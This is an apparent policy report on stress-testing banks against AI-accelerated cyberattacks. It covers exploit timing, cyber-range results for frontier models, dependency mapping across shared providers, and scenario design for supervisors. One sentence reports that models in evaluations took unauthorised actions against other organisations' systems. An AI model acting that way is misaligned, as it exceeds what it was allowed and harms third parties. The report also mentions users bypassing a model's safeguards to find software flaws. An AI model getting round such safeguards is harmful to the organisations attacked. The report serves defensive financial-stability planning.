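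These scores are success rates. They support the assumption that an exploit for a new flaw will often exist soon after the patch, but they don't measure whether the delay is two hours or 20.

The same difficulty affects a much-quoted estimate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably. In May 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling about every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the research group METR found a similar doubling time for software engineering, 4.2 months. The article also describes a limit of AISI's method, which capped the amount of text a model could process on each task. Without the cap, success rates would have been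 too high for a reliable estimate.

Crisanto and colleagues connect the doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete to defenders having less time. The connection is indirect, because a model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily faster at short ones. The doubling rate is more useful for judging how quickly a scenario will go out of date. The Bank of England's CORST26, for example, will take about 15 months from launch to published findings. Over that period, the tasks that models can complete would become about nine times longer if their length doubled every 4.7 months, or nearly four times longer at the older rate of eight months. Supervisors can't infer from this that the exploit time will fall to a ninth, but they should expect attackers in 2027 to manage attacks that they couldn't when the Bank wrote the test.

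AISI also tests whether models can carry out an attack from beginning to end on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with 32 steps between the attacker and a protected database. A human expert would need roughly 14 to 20 hours to complete it. According to the ESRB, models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. A few months later, Mythos Preview completed the whole range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a power plant, in three of ten.

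Those results are seriously limited because the networks had known weaknesses, fewer machines than a real company, and no staff or software to detect and stop the intruder. The models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

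AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to last much longer than it did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, an AISI cyber range, in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments,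 and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

This removes one of the old grounds for dismissing the ranges, that models only beat weak networks with a route laid out for them. If 100 banks were as hard to attack as Zero Energy, a median run against each would cost about $17,000 in total, so an attacker would have little financial reason to target only one.

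The caveat about human defenders still applies, because a network can follow best practice and have nobody monitoring it overnight. AISI's result is strong evidence about security controls, but it doesn't show whether a bank's staff would have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours. An earlier evaluation gives some reason to think they might, because the model was weaker at evasion, the skill an intruder most needs against an active defender. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

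Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but AISI found that it solved a hardened network in every run it finished. Both findings can be true because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A supervisor should be wary of applying either finding to a particular bank.

AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in connection with the tests. The safeguards are less reassuring over the length of a supervisory exercise because open models, which anyone can run without a provider's safeguards, could catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's November performance between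 March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

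### Evidence that defenders have more time

The strongest reason for doubt is that attackers never use most flaws. Google's series leaves these out, so its figure of minus seven days describes only the flaws that attackers chose. Clubic reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 surge in recorded flaws to AI, but finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. On that evidence, a bank that treated every new flaw as an emergency would waste most of its effort.

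This matters a lot for a general patching deadline, because the deadline also applies to the other 98.6%, but much less for a stress test. The stress test scenario already assumes that attackers use the flaw, so the supervisor needs to know how fast they do so, which Google's sample measures.

Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited grows as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of 100,000 recorded flaws would be exploited, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn.

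Other counts are less alarming. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, more than the 78 in 2024 but fewer than the 100 in 2023, and within the range of the previous four years. Attackers' use of zero-days was therefore fairly stable, at least until the end of 2025.

Events in October 2026 came close to a natural experiment on how much time defenders have. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people expected attackers with AI to exploit the flaws before defenders could install the fixes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation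 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

In the PHP case, attackers had a working exploit within five days, which fits the view that exploits now arrive quickly. But mass exploitation took more than five days, if it happened at all, compared with a few hours in the reports that the ESRB cites. Defenders were unusually alert, however. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers might have done better against a flaw that received less publicity.

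Those organisations also showed that a defender can close the exposure window without a patch. If a bank can block the vulnerable route within six hours, the formula can use six hours instead of the bank's remediation time. But the bank may then have to count the blocked service as disrupted and compare the length of that disruption with its impact tolerance. A website can limit visitors for a few days more easily than a bank can limit payments.

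The NCSC's assessment of the threat changed over the autumn. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation, although Linux maintainers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

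None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This suggests the attackers mostly exploited flaws that organisations had neglected to fix, and did not need to strike before a new patch could be installed. Some may also be existing criminals who have switched to AI tools, in which case total attacks would rise by less than attacks involving AI. Crisanto and colleagues describe a similar earlier case, in which one attacker used commercial AI models to help break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, adapting exploits in hours instead of days or weeks. Standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the weaknesses.

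### Defenders with the same models

Defenders also use frontier models, with some good results. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test version of its cloud platform for configuration errors, and reports that it found and fixed several real problems. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

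These examples concern finding flaws and investigating intrusions, but the formula depends on a later stage, when the vendor has written a patch and the bank has it working. The gains at that stage are much less visible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, or about one fix for every 22 reports still waiting.

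Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A criminal doesn't care if an AI agent breaks something on someone else's network, but a bank that lets an agent change its payment system will want a person to approve each step. This favours attackers for as long as approval takes longer than writing an exploit. That would change if banks came to trust AI agents with routine patching. Supervisors should look for evidence of this in remediation times, since a bank's security budget and the number of flaws it has found won't show it.

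### Clock settings that a test can defend

No single estimate of how much time defenders have fits all this evidence, so a supervisor can run the same scenario with several estimates and see at which one a bank's arrangements stop working.

| Setting | First exploitation | Exposure, 30-day remediation | Exposure, 3-day remediation | What the setting mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 days after the patch | 25 days | 0 days | Whether the bank can patch urgently at all |
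| Central | 12 hours after the patch | 29.5 days | 2.5 days | Whether it can block access while it tests the patch |
| Severe | 7 days before the patch | 37 days | 10 days | Whether it can detect, contain and recover without a patch |

The slow setting matches Google's average for 2023 and the outer limit of the PHP case. It is lenient, but a bank that patches monthly would still find it hard to meet. A setting of 30 or 60 days would reflect how quickly attackers moved from 2018 to 2022, and is worth running only as a comparison.

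The central setting depends most on judgement. It fits the ESRB's reports of well under a day, the NCSC's advice to patch within hours and the rising scores on ExploitGym, but nobody has published a measured distribution of exploit times for attackers with frontier models. Any setting from about two hours to two days would be defensible. Across that range, the exposure of a bank that needs three days to patch falls only from about three days to one. For a bank that needs 30 days, the choice makes almost no difference, so supervisors needn't spend long on it.

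Two more intervals complete the timeline. The time from the first victim to widespread attacks could reasonably range from a few hours, as in the reports the ESRB cites, to more than five days, as with PHP. For the time from entry to control of a bank's important systems, the Zero Energy runs suggest five to 15 hours, with the attacker first moving to other machines after about half an hour. Supervisors should choose these values to suit the date when they will use the results, and recheck them whenever a new model does markedly better in AISI's tests.

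Of the three settings, the severe one has the best support in recorded attacks. It is based on what Mandiant's investigators found in 2025, so even a bank that doubts every forecast about AI would still have to explain how it would manage for a week without a patch.

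## Finding the providers and software that many institutions share

The exposure window measures how long one bank is open to attack through one flaw, but not how many banks are open to the same attack. That number depends on the software banks run and the companies they buy services from. Before writing a scenario in which several banks fail together, a supervisor has to find the software and providers they share, or the choice of which banks fail will be guesswork.

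### Tracing a service to what it depends on

The work starts with the services whose loss would do the most harm, such as outgoing payments, cash withdrawals and the settlement of securities trades. It starts there rather than with the supplier lists that banks already keep because a large bank may have hundreds of technology contracts, most of which have little effect on these services.

For each service, the bank's engineers trace everything it depends on: the bank's own systems, the companies that host or operate them, those companies' subcontractors, and the software on all the machines. Much of that software contains open source components, freely available code that volunteers often maintain. A bank that buys a finished product may not know which components it contains, so it has to ask the vendor for a software bill of materials, a list of the components and their versions. The version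 matters because a flaw may affect one release and not the next.

The supervisor then combines the banks' answers and counts how many banks depend on each node, meaning each provider, product or component on the map. One bank may list "AWS", another may give the legal name Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, and a third may name only a payments supplier whose product runs on Amazon's computers. A supervisor who counts these as three providers will miss that all three banks depend on Amazon. Finally, the supervisor estimates how long each bank would need to replace a node it depends on, and whether the bank could manage without it in the meantime.

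Here is what a supervisor might find after tracing outgoing payments at 20 invented banks.

| Node | Banks with a contract | Banks that depend on it | Time to replace it | Workaround within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | 7 | 12 | Over a year | A few banks can use a second region |
| Payment software supplier | 5 | 5 | Nine months | None |
| Open source encryption library | 0 | 17 | Years, but days to patch | Block access from outside |
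| Staff login service | 9 | 11 | Three months | Emergency accounts |
| AI model for fraud checks | 1 | 8 | Weeks | Return to older fixed rules |

Seven banks have a contract with the cloud company, but 12 depend on it, because the payment software supplier runs its product there for the other five. No bank has a contract for the encryption library, the most widely shared node.

A minor software product can matter as much as a well-known company. In May and June 2023, attackers exploited a zero-day vulnerability in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that the attacks affected 66 million people and more than 2,500 organisations, many of them in finance. A bank that ranked its suppliers by annual spending would probably have put a file-transfer program near the bottom.

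A supervisor can begin with two or three services and trace further only where several banks name the same provider or software, because a map of every service at every bank would be out of date before anyone finished it.

### Twenty banks and one cloud region

Suppose each of the 20 banks has a 5% chance of compromise over some period. If the chances are independent, the probability that exactly *k* banks fall is

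*P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)*

where *C(20, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of 20. Adding up the results for five banks and more gives about 0.3%.

Now suppose that 12 of the banks share a cloud region and fall only if it does, and that the region also has a 5% chance of falling. The other eight remain independent. The expected number of banks that fall is still one, because each bank's risk is unchanged. But the chance that five or more fall together is now about 5%, nearly 20 times what it was.

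| Arrangement | Expected banks hit | No bank hit | Five or more hit | Ten or more hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent | 1 | 36% | 0.3% | Almost never |
| 12 share one provider | 1 | 63% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 split evenly between two providers | 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.3% |

A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own risk, or at the average number of incidents, would see no difference between these arrangements. The record of past incidents could also mislead the supervisor, because no bank is hit in 63% of periods when the banks share a provider, compared with 36% when they are independent. A few years without incidents are therefore weak evidence that a concentrated sector is safe.

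Adding a second provider doubles the chance of losing five or more banks, because the failure of either provider would take down six. But it cuts the chance of losing ten or more from 5% to 0.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many banks the financial system can lose at once and still function.

The 5% is invented, and nobody has published a reliable figure for a real bank or cloud company. The calculation is useful for comparing arrangements, but its results aren't forecasts.

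### Why market share is a poor guide

Amazon has about 30% of the world's cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 13%, according to figures that Rodríguez Fernández cites. These shares cover every industry and use, and they don't measure how much a bank depends on each provider. A bank might spend most of its cloud budget on data analysis that it could suspend for a week, but only a tiny part of its technology budget on the company that connects it to the payment system.

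Suppose an outage lasts three days and each bank can tolerate one day without outgoing payments. If the outage hits a provider with 12 bank customers that can all switch to an alternative within four hours, no bank exceeds its tolerance. If it hits a provider with five bank customers that have no alternative, each bank exceeds its tolerance by two days, for a total of ten bank-days, even though market share would make this provider look less than half as important as the first.

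Substitutability, the ease with which customers can replace a provider, also changes the odds in the example of the 20 banks. If each of the 12 banks has a 50% chance of switching in time when the cloud region fails, the chance of losing five or more banks falls only from 5% to about 4%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to about 0.7%. Fallbacks therefore greatly reduce the chance of a large event only if they are reliable.

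That result assumes that one bank's switch doesn't prevent another's. If all 12 banks plan to move to the same alternative provider and it has room for only three, nine stay down and the chance of losing five or more is back at 5%. The supervisor therefore has to count how many banks plan to use each alternative and ask that provider how many new customers it could take in a day.

### The DORA register and its gaps

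In the EU, DORA requires financial institutions to keep a register of information on all their contracts for technology services and to submit it to the authorities, as the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* explains. A supervisor can use these registers to count the banks that have contracts with a given provider, without sending out a new questionnaire.

In a trial run in 2024, almost 1,000 institutions submitted their registers. Of these, 6.5% passed all 116 data quality checks and nearly half failed five or more, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). The European Banking Authority added a review of the registers' content in 2026 and warned that institutions might have to resubmit them.

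Even with better data, contract registers would leave gaps. The ESRB warns that the registers might not fully capture dependencies further down the supply chain, including open source components, because a bank that uses free code usually has no supplier to list. Some institutions are also exempt from keeping a register. In the example above, counting contracts would identify seven of the 12 banks that depend on the cloud region and none of the 17 that depend on the encryption library.

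Incident reports can fill some of these gaps, because a failure exposes dependencies that nobody had written down. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents at EU financial institutions in 2025 and attributes 29% of them to failures at third parties. About 8% affected more than ten countries.

That 29% comes to about 980 reports, but institutions affected by the same failure each report it separately. Many small banks belong to groups that share one infrastructure, so a single failure can generate dozens of reports. The 980 could therefore represent hundreds of separate failures or a few dozen large ones. Supervisors need to know which, and grouping the reports by provider and start time would help them find out. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to analyse the registers and incident reports together, which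 should make this easier.

The same data are somewhat reassuring. Although trouble could spread through a shared node, fewer than 18% of the major incidents in 2025 affected other financial institutions. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions.

### Critical providers in the EU and the UK

Authorities in the EU and the UK can now directly oversee technology providers that they have designated as critical third parties because many financial institutions depend on them.

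The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) published the EU's first list of critical technology providers in November 2025. They began with the registers, then assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily institutions could replace it. Providers could respond before the final decision. The list has 19 providers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

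For each provider, a lead overseer can request information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. DORA also provides for financial penalties in some circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reported that risk managers doubted from the start how far this power would reach. The EU had listed some providers' European subsidiaries, but its control over American cloud companies could still be limited.

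The UK took five years to designate its first critical third parties. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw their resilience more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). Legislation followed in 2023 and the regulators' rules in January 2025. Regulators began overseeing the first four providers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

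On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Bottomline and Form3 handle payments and are far smaller than Amazon, so the Treasury evidently considered more than size. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, and the Treasury expects the number of designated providers to stay small. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026).

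Supervisors still need a dependency map, because the two lists identify providers that matter to many institutions but don't show which banks use them for which services. A provider that five banks can't do without may also never be designated. The lists are more useful for getting information from providers. A bank has little power to make a cloud company explain how its zones depend on one another, but the overseers can ask and pass what they learn to the people designing the test.

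British supervisors will soon have better data of their own. From 18 March 2027, firms must report operational incidents and third-party arrangements under a new regime, and regulators will use these reports to identify further candidates for designation, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The UK and EU authorities have also had an agreement since January 2026 to share information on the providers they oversee.

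### AI developers as a separate dependency

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the EU's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, according to Business Quarter. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI providers along with the cloud companies. By July its chair was more cautious, saying there "may come a time" to designate specific AI firms.

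Three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models in use at UK financial firms in a 2024 Bank of England survey, up from 18% in 2022, according to Rodríguez Fernández. A newer survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

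The two percentages measure different things, so a supervisor can't multiply them to estimate how many important systems depend on three companies. A supervisor also can't tell from either figure what would stop working if a model failed. A chatbot that drafts letters and a model that approves payments may both count as highly material, but only the second would delay people's wages if it failed. The data on shares of model supply is also from 2024, which is old for such a fast-moving market.

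AI models are easy to miss when mapping shared providers because they are often built into other products. A bank may have a contract with a fraud-detection company that sends every transaction to an OpenAI model running on a cloud company's computers. A failure at the cloud company could then stop the bank's fraud checks, even if the bank hosts everything else itself.

Governments can also cut off access, as the US did in June 2026 when it issued an export control directive on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the US government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. The government later allowed 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. It lifted the directive once Anthropic added a safeguard that dealt with the problem.

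Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues describe a cut-off for foreign users, while the ESRB writes that Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers to comply. A bank in Frankfurt would have lost access under either account. The ESRB seems to be right at least about Mythos 5, because the 100 American organisations that were exempted would not have needed permission if they had kept their access.

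The episode gives a realistic length for a scenario, 19 days without advance notice, but it is weak evidence of how much damage losing a model would cause. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few banks can have built anything important on it. Losing a model that banks had used for a year would be a harder test. If a bank relied on AI to cut its remediation time from 14 days to five, and attackers needed 12 hours to write an exploit, losing the model would lengthen the bank's exposure window from 4.5 days to 13.5.

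Switching to another American developer would protect a bank from a technical failure at Anthropic, but not from a wider US directive. The ESRB notes that only one prominent developer, Mistral of France, has its headquarters in the EU. A supervisor can include this risk on the map by adding the home government as a separate node, linked to every developer it could order to withdraw a model. Banks could also keep a less capable open model on their own computers, since nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded.

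### How many banks, and for how long

Past failures can keep the numbers in a scenario realistic. None of the failures below involved an attacker, so they are a better guide to how widely disruption spreads than to how severe an attack could be.

| Event | Who was affected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | Minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the computers |
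| T2 payment system, February 2025 | Banks across the euro area | About 10 hours |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Banks and customers in Spain and Portugal | About 10 hours, with most firms normal the next day |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Customers of at least five UK banks | At least part of a working day |

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could not start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Six days later the company reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. A stress scenario that ends when the provider announces a fix would leave out most of the disruption.

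The failure also shows that a product's market share can understate the damage it can cause. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers were hit, but the damage was widespread because those computers belonged disproportionately to large organisations that run services many others rely on.

T2 is the system that euro area banks use to make large payments to one another. It stopped on 27 February 2025 because of a hardware fault that nobody had seen before in similar systems, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. The central banks that run it had a second site ready, but the outage lasted about ten hours, partly because staff checked the integrity of the data before restarting. Some people received their salaries and pensions late. A separate system for instant payments had only about an hour of partial disruption, which made it a possible substitute for small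 urgent payments.

During the blackout two months later, the data centres of major Spanish and Portuguese banks kept running on generators. Customers still couldn't pay, because their phones had no connection and shops' card terminals had no power. No bank would have found this weakness by tracing its own suppliers, so a payments map also has to include what customers need in order to pay.

The Google Cloud outage affected at least five banks. The count may be low because it relies on press reports, which name the brands that people complain about and can miss a bank whose back office has stopped working.

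An assumed disruption of about ten hours is well supported for a provider that can switch to a healthy backup. Several days is more realistic when each customer has to repair its own machines. If an attacker also destroyed the backups, services could stay down for longer, and the Danish test's assumption of at least a week would be reasonable. To estimate how many banks would be affected, a supervisor can count the dependent banks on the map and subtract only those that have shown they can switch.

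### Are large providers safer?

Concentration can also improve security. A large cloud company can hire security specialists that a small bank can't afford, and when it repairs a flaw in its own systems, it protects all its customers at once. If the 12 banks in the example left their provider and ran their own systems, some of them would probably be easier to attack.

In the example, the provider would have to be nearly 20 times less likely to fail than a bank on its own to bring the chance of losing five or more banks together down to 0.3%, the same as if all 20 were independent. Suppose it is only five times less likely to fail, with a 1% chance compared with a bank's 5%. The expected number of banks hit falls from one to about 0.5, but the chance of losing five or more together is about 1%, roughly four times as high as if all 20 were independent.

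Frontier AI may shift this comparison in the providers' favour. If cheaper attacks doubled each independent bank's risk to 10%, the chance that five or more of 20 went down at once would rise from 0.3% to about 4%, even if they shared nothing. A provider would then need to be a little more than twice as safe as a bank to match that. A shared provider would still make the largest events more likely, because 20 independent banks would almost never lose ten at once even at the higher risk, whereas a single failure of the provider would take down 12.

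It is hard to establish how much safer large providers are in practice. Clancy reported complaints in December that big technology companies patch poorly, which is a reason not to assume a large advantage. Designation is not evidence either way, because the Treasury told Parliament that it implies no judgement on a provider's security, according to HSF Kramer. Better security also addresses only some of the ways a provider can fail. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10% of the EU's major incidents in 2025, and CrowdStrike, a security company, disabled its customers' computers with its own update.

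Overseers can ask the designated providers for their remediation times, measured from patch release, as they are for banks. Until those figures are available, supervisors have little basis for assuming that a large provider is much less likely to fail than the banks that depend on it.

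## Designing scenarios for fast, simultaneous attacks

A dependency map shows a supervisor how many banks one failure could reach. A scenario adds a cause, a timetable and the decisions people have to make. In the FSB's August letter, Andrew Bailey called on people to prepare for "more severe scenarios" of simultaneous disruption (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey also warned that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). A scenario writer can make each of these a parameter. Speed determines how much warning banks get, scale determines how many of them fail together, and economics determines who can afford to attack.

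The Bank of England is the furthest along in planning such a test. In October it was still considering whether to stress test AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank confirmed the frontier AI scenario for its 2027 test. The test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual firms and the whole sector would restore services.

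Few participants should object to the scenario's subject. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms answering a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Participants are more likely to argue about the scenario's severity. Business Quarter's account of the plan does not specify the attacker, the duration or the number of affected firms.

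### Eight choices

A scenario writer starts with who is attacking and why, because the aim affects how the attack unfolds. A thief needs payments to keep working until the stolen money has been moved. A state that wants disruption benefits from failures the public can see, so it may wait for payday. Severe scenarios used to require a state attacker, but the ESRB expects that attackers who previously could not mount advanced operations will be able to do so on a relatively low budget. A criminal group is therefore a defensible choice of attacker, even for a wide attack. An accident is also a defensible cause, since Martin reports that models in evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. Participants should not be told the cause or motive at the start, so that the supervisor can see who delays decisions until the attacker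 has been identified.

Exercise designers take the shared node from the dependency map. They sometimes invent a company for this role, because naming a real one could suggest to markets or criminals that the supervisor considers it weak. ICI's *Examining Broader Resiliency Challenges Beyond Traditional Cybersecurity Threats* describes a 2025 exercise in which 42 member firms of the US fund industry's association dealt with an outage at CoreDataX, a fictional company. However, a bank can't look up its contract with an invented company or check when it last tested switching to a competitor. A supervisor can avoid this problem by telling each bank privately which of its real products the invented one stands for.

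Warning time here means the time between public disclosure of the flaw and the first attack. Recorded attacks and tests of AI models support scenarios with anything from no warning to about five days, and 14 days is useful as a lenient comparison. A scenario with two weeks' warning mostly shows a supervisor how a bank ranks its patches, while one with 12 hours shows whether anyone on duty at night has the authority to switch off a service.

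The map sets an upper limit on the number of institutions affected. If a provider fails, the scenario writer can assume that every dependent bank goes down except those that have shown they can switch. A software flaw affects banks less uniformly, because some will have patched it and attackers will not get into all the rest. The writer can reasonably assume that anywhere from a quarter of the product's users to all of them are affected. If only one or two banks are hit, the others can lend staff and carry payments, so the supervisor learns little about competition for help.

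A scenario can assume that the vendor's patch works, fails or does not exist. After CrowdStrike, it is easy to justify assuming that a patch breaks something, particularly if the vendor had to rush. A week without a patch matches Google's average for 2025, and a longer wait is reasonable for open source components because the ESRB warns that their maintainers may lack the capacity to keep up. The assumption about the patch tests whether a bank can run a service safely while the flaw remains.

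A scenario can make data unavailable or, as in CST22, corrupt it. Corrupted data tests whether a bank can tell which copy to trust. Corrupting data at every affected bank is hard to justify, because the attacker would have to understand how each one keeps its records. Corrupting it at two or three banks and making it unavailable at the others is easier to justify and lets the supervisor compare the two problems.

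A scenario can keep a bank's defensive AI tools available or have their provider withdraw them. The US export control in June lasted 19 days, which supports making the withdrawal last the whole exercise. The supervisor can then see whether staff can still examine their systems by hand and how much slower they are without the tools.

Designers also choose what follows the first attack. A second wave shows whether banks restored their systems without fixing the flaw. A false rumour works best if it concerns a bank that has not been attacked, because that bank then has to prove that nothing is wrong. One further wave and one or two rumours are enough for a 72-hour scenario, because adding more would mainly test staff fatigue.

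### The ESRB's narratives as test material

The ESRB's July note includes three hypothetical narratives, in order of severity. The ESRB attached no likelihood to them and intended them to help discussion, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished tests. But they are the most detailed official narratives about frontier AI and finance, and supervisors will be tempted to use them as scenarios. The table compares them with the eight choices.

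| Choice | Gradual loss of trust | Long-term espionage | Disruption of core infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and aim | Criminals and state-affiliated groups, for money | Highly capable states, for secrets | A state, to disrupt and destroy confidence |
| Shared node | None | None | Payment, clearing and settlement systems |
| Warning | Intelligence finds AI in more attacks | Banks mistake the signs for system noise | Intelligence expects attacks on other industries |
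| Number affected | Not given, but one bank goes into resolution | Most large banks and authorities | Not given |
| Patch | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Data | Stolen or erased at crypto firms | Copied | Not given |
| Defensive AI | No authorised access in the EU | Authorities have no access | No comparable models in the EU |
| What follows | Customers move deposits, agencies cut ratings | Foreign competitors gain an advantage | Disinformation, then attacks by criminals and activists |

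The narrative about gradual loss of trust is useful because it shows how a bank can be harmed without any important service stopping. A cyber stress test that measures only recovery times would miss the lost deposits, downgrades and higher funding costs. But the ESRB doesn't estimate how many customers leave or how quickly, so the scenario writer has to decide. The narrative fits a loss of 2% of deposits in a year, which is a commercial problem, as well as a loss of 20% in a weekend, which a bank may not survive.

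The espionage narrative is the hardest to turn into a stress test because the financial system keeps working throughout. It is still useful because the victims include the authorities. In it, spies establish themselves in most large banks and authorities within three months, and several central banks remain convinced that nobody has got in. Most exercises assume that the authorities' own email and meeting systems are safe. A supervisor could use this in another scenario by telling participants halfway through that the attacker has been reading the crisis group's messages. Three months is the only definite length of time in any of the narratives.

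The narrative about core infrastructure comes closest to what Bailey asked for. A state prepares attacks on several infrastructures, fears that the AI model it is using will leak, and strikes early. It spreads disinformation at the same time and gives the model to criminals, who join in. The combination is believable because it all follows from one attacker's decisions. But the ESRB assumes that the infrastructures' contingency arrangements can't absorb the attack. A test should leave that open, because the supervisor wants to find out whether they can. The ESRB also doesn't say which services stop or for how long.

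None of the narratives begins with a flaw in software that many banks use or with the failure of a cloud or AI provider, although the ESRB treats both as major risks elsewhere in the note. A supervisor who relied only on the narratives would therefore have no scenario that starts in shared technology.

### Seventy-two hours

All figures in the following scenario are illustrative. Of 20 invented banks, 12 use the same program, called the gateway here, to connect their payment systems to the outside world. After a patch comes out, the 12 banks finish installing it at evenly spaced times over 21 days. Attackers get into half of the banks that are exposed when the attack begins.

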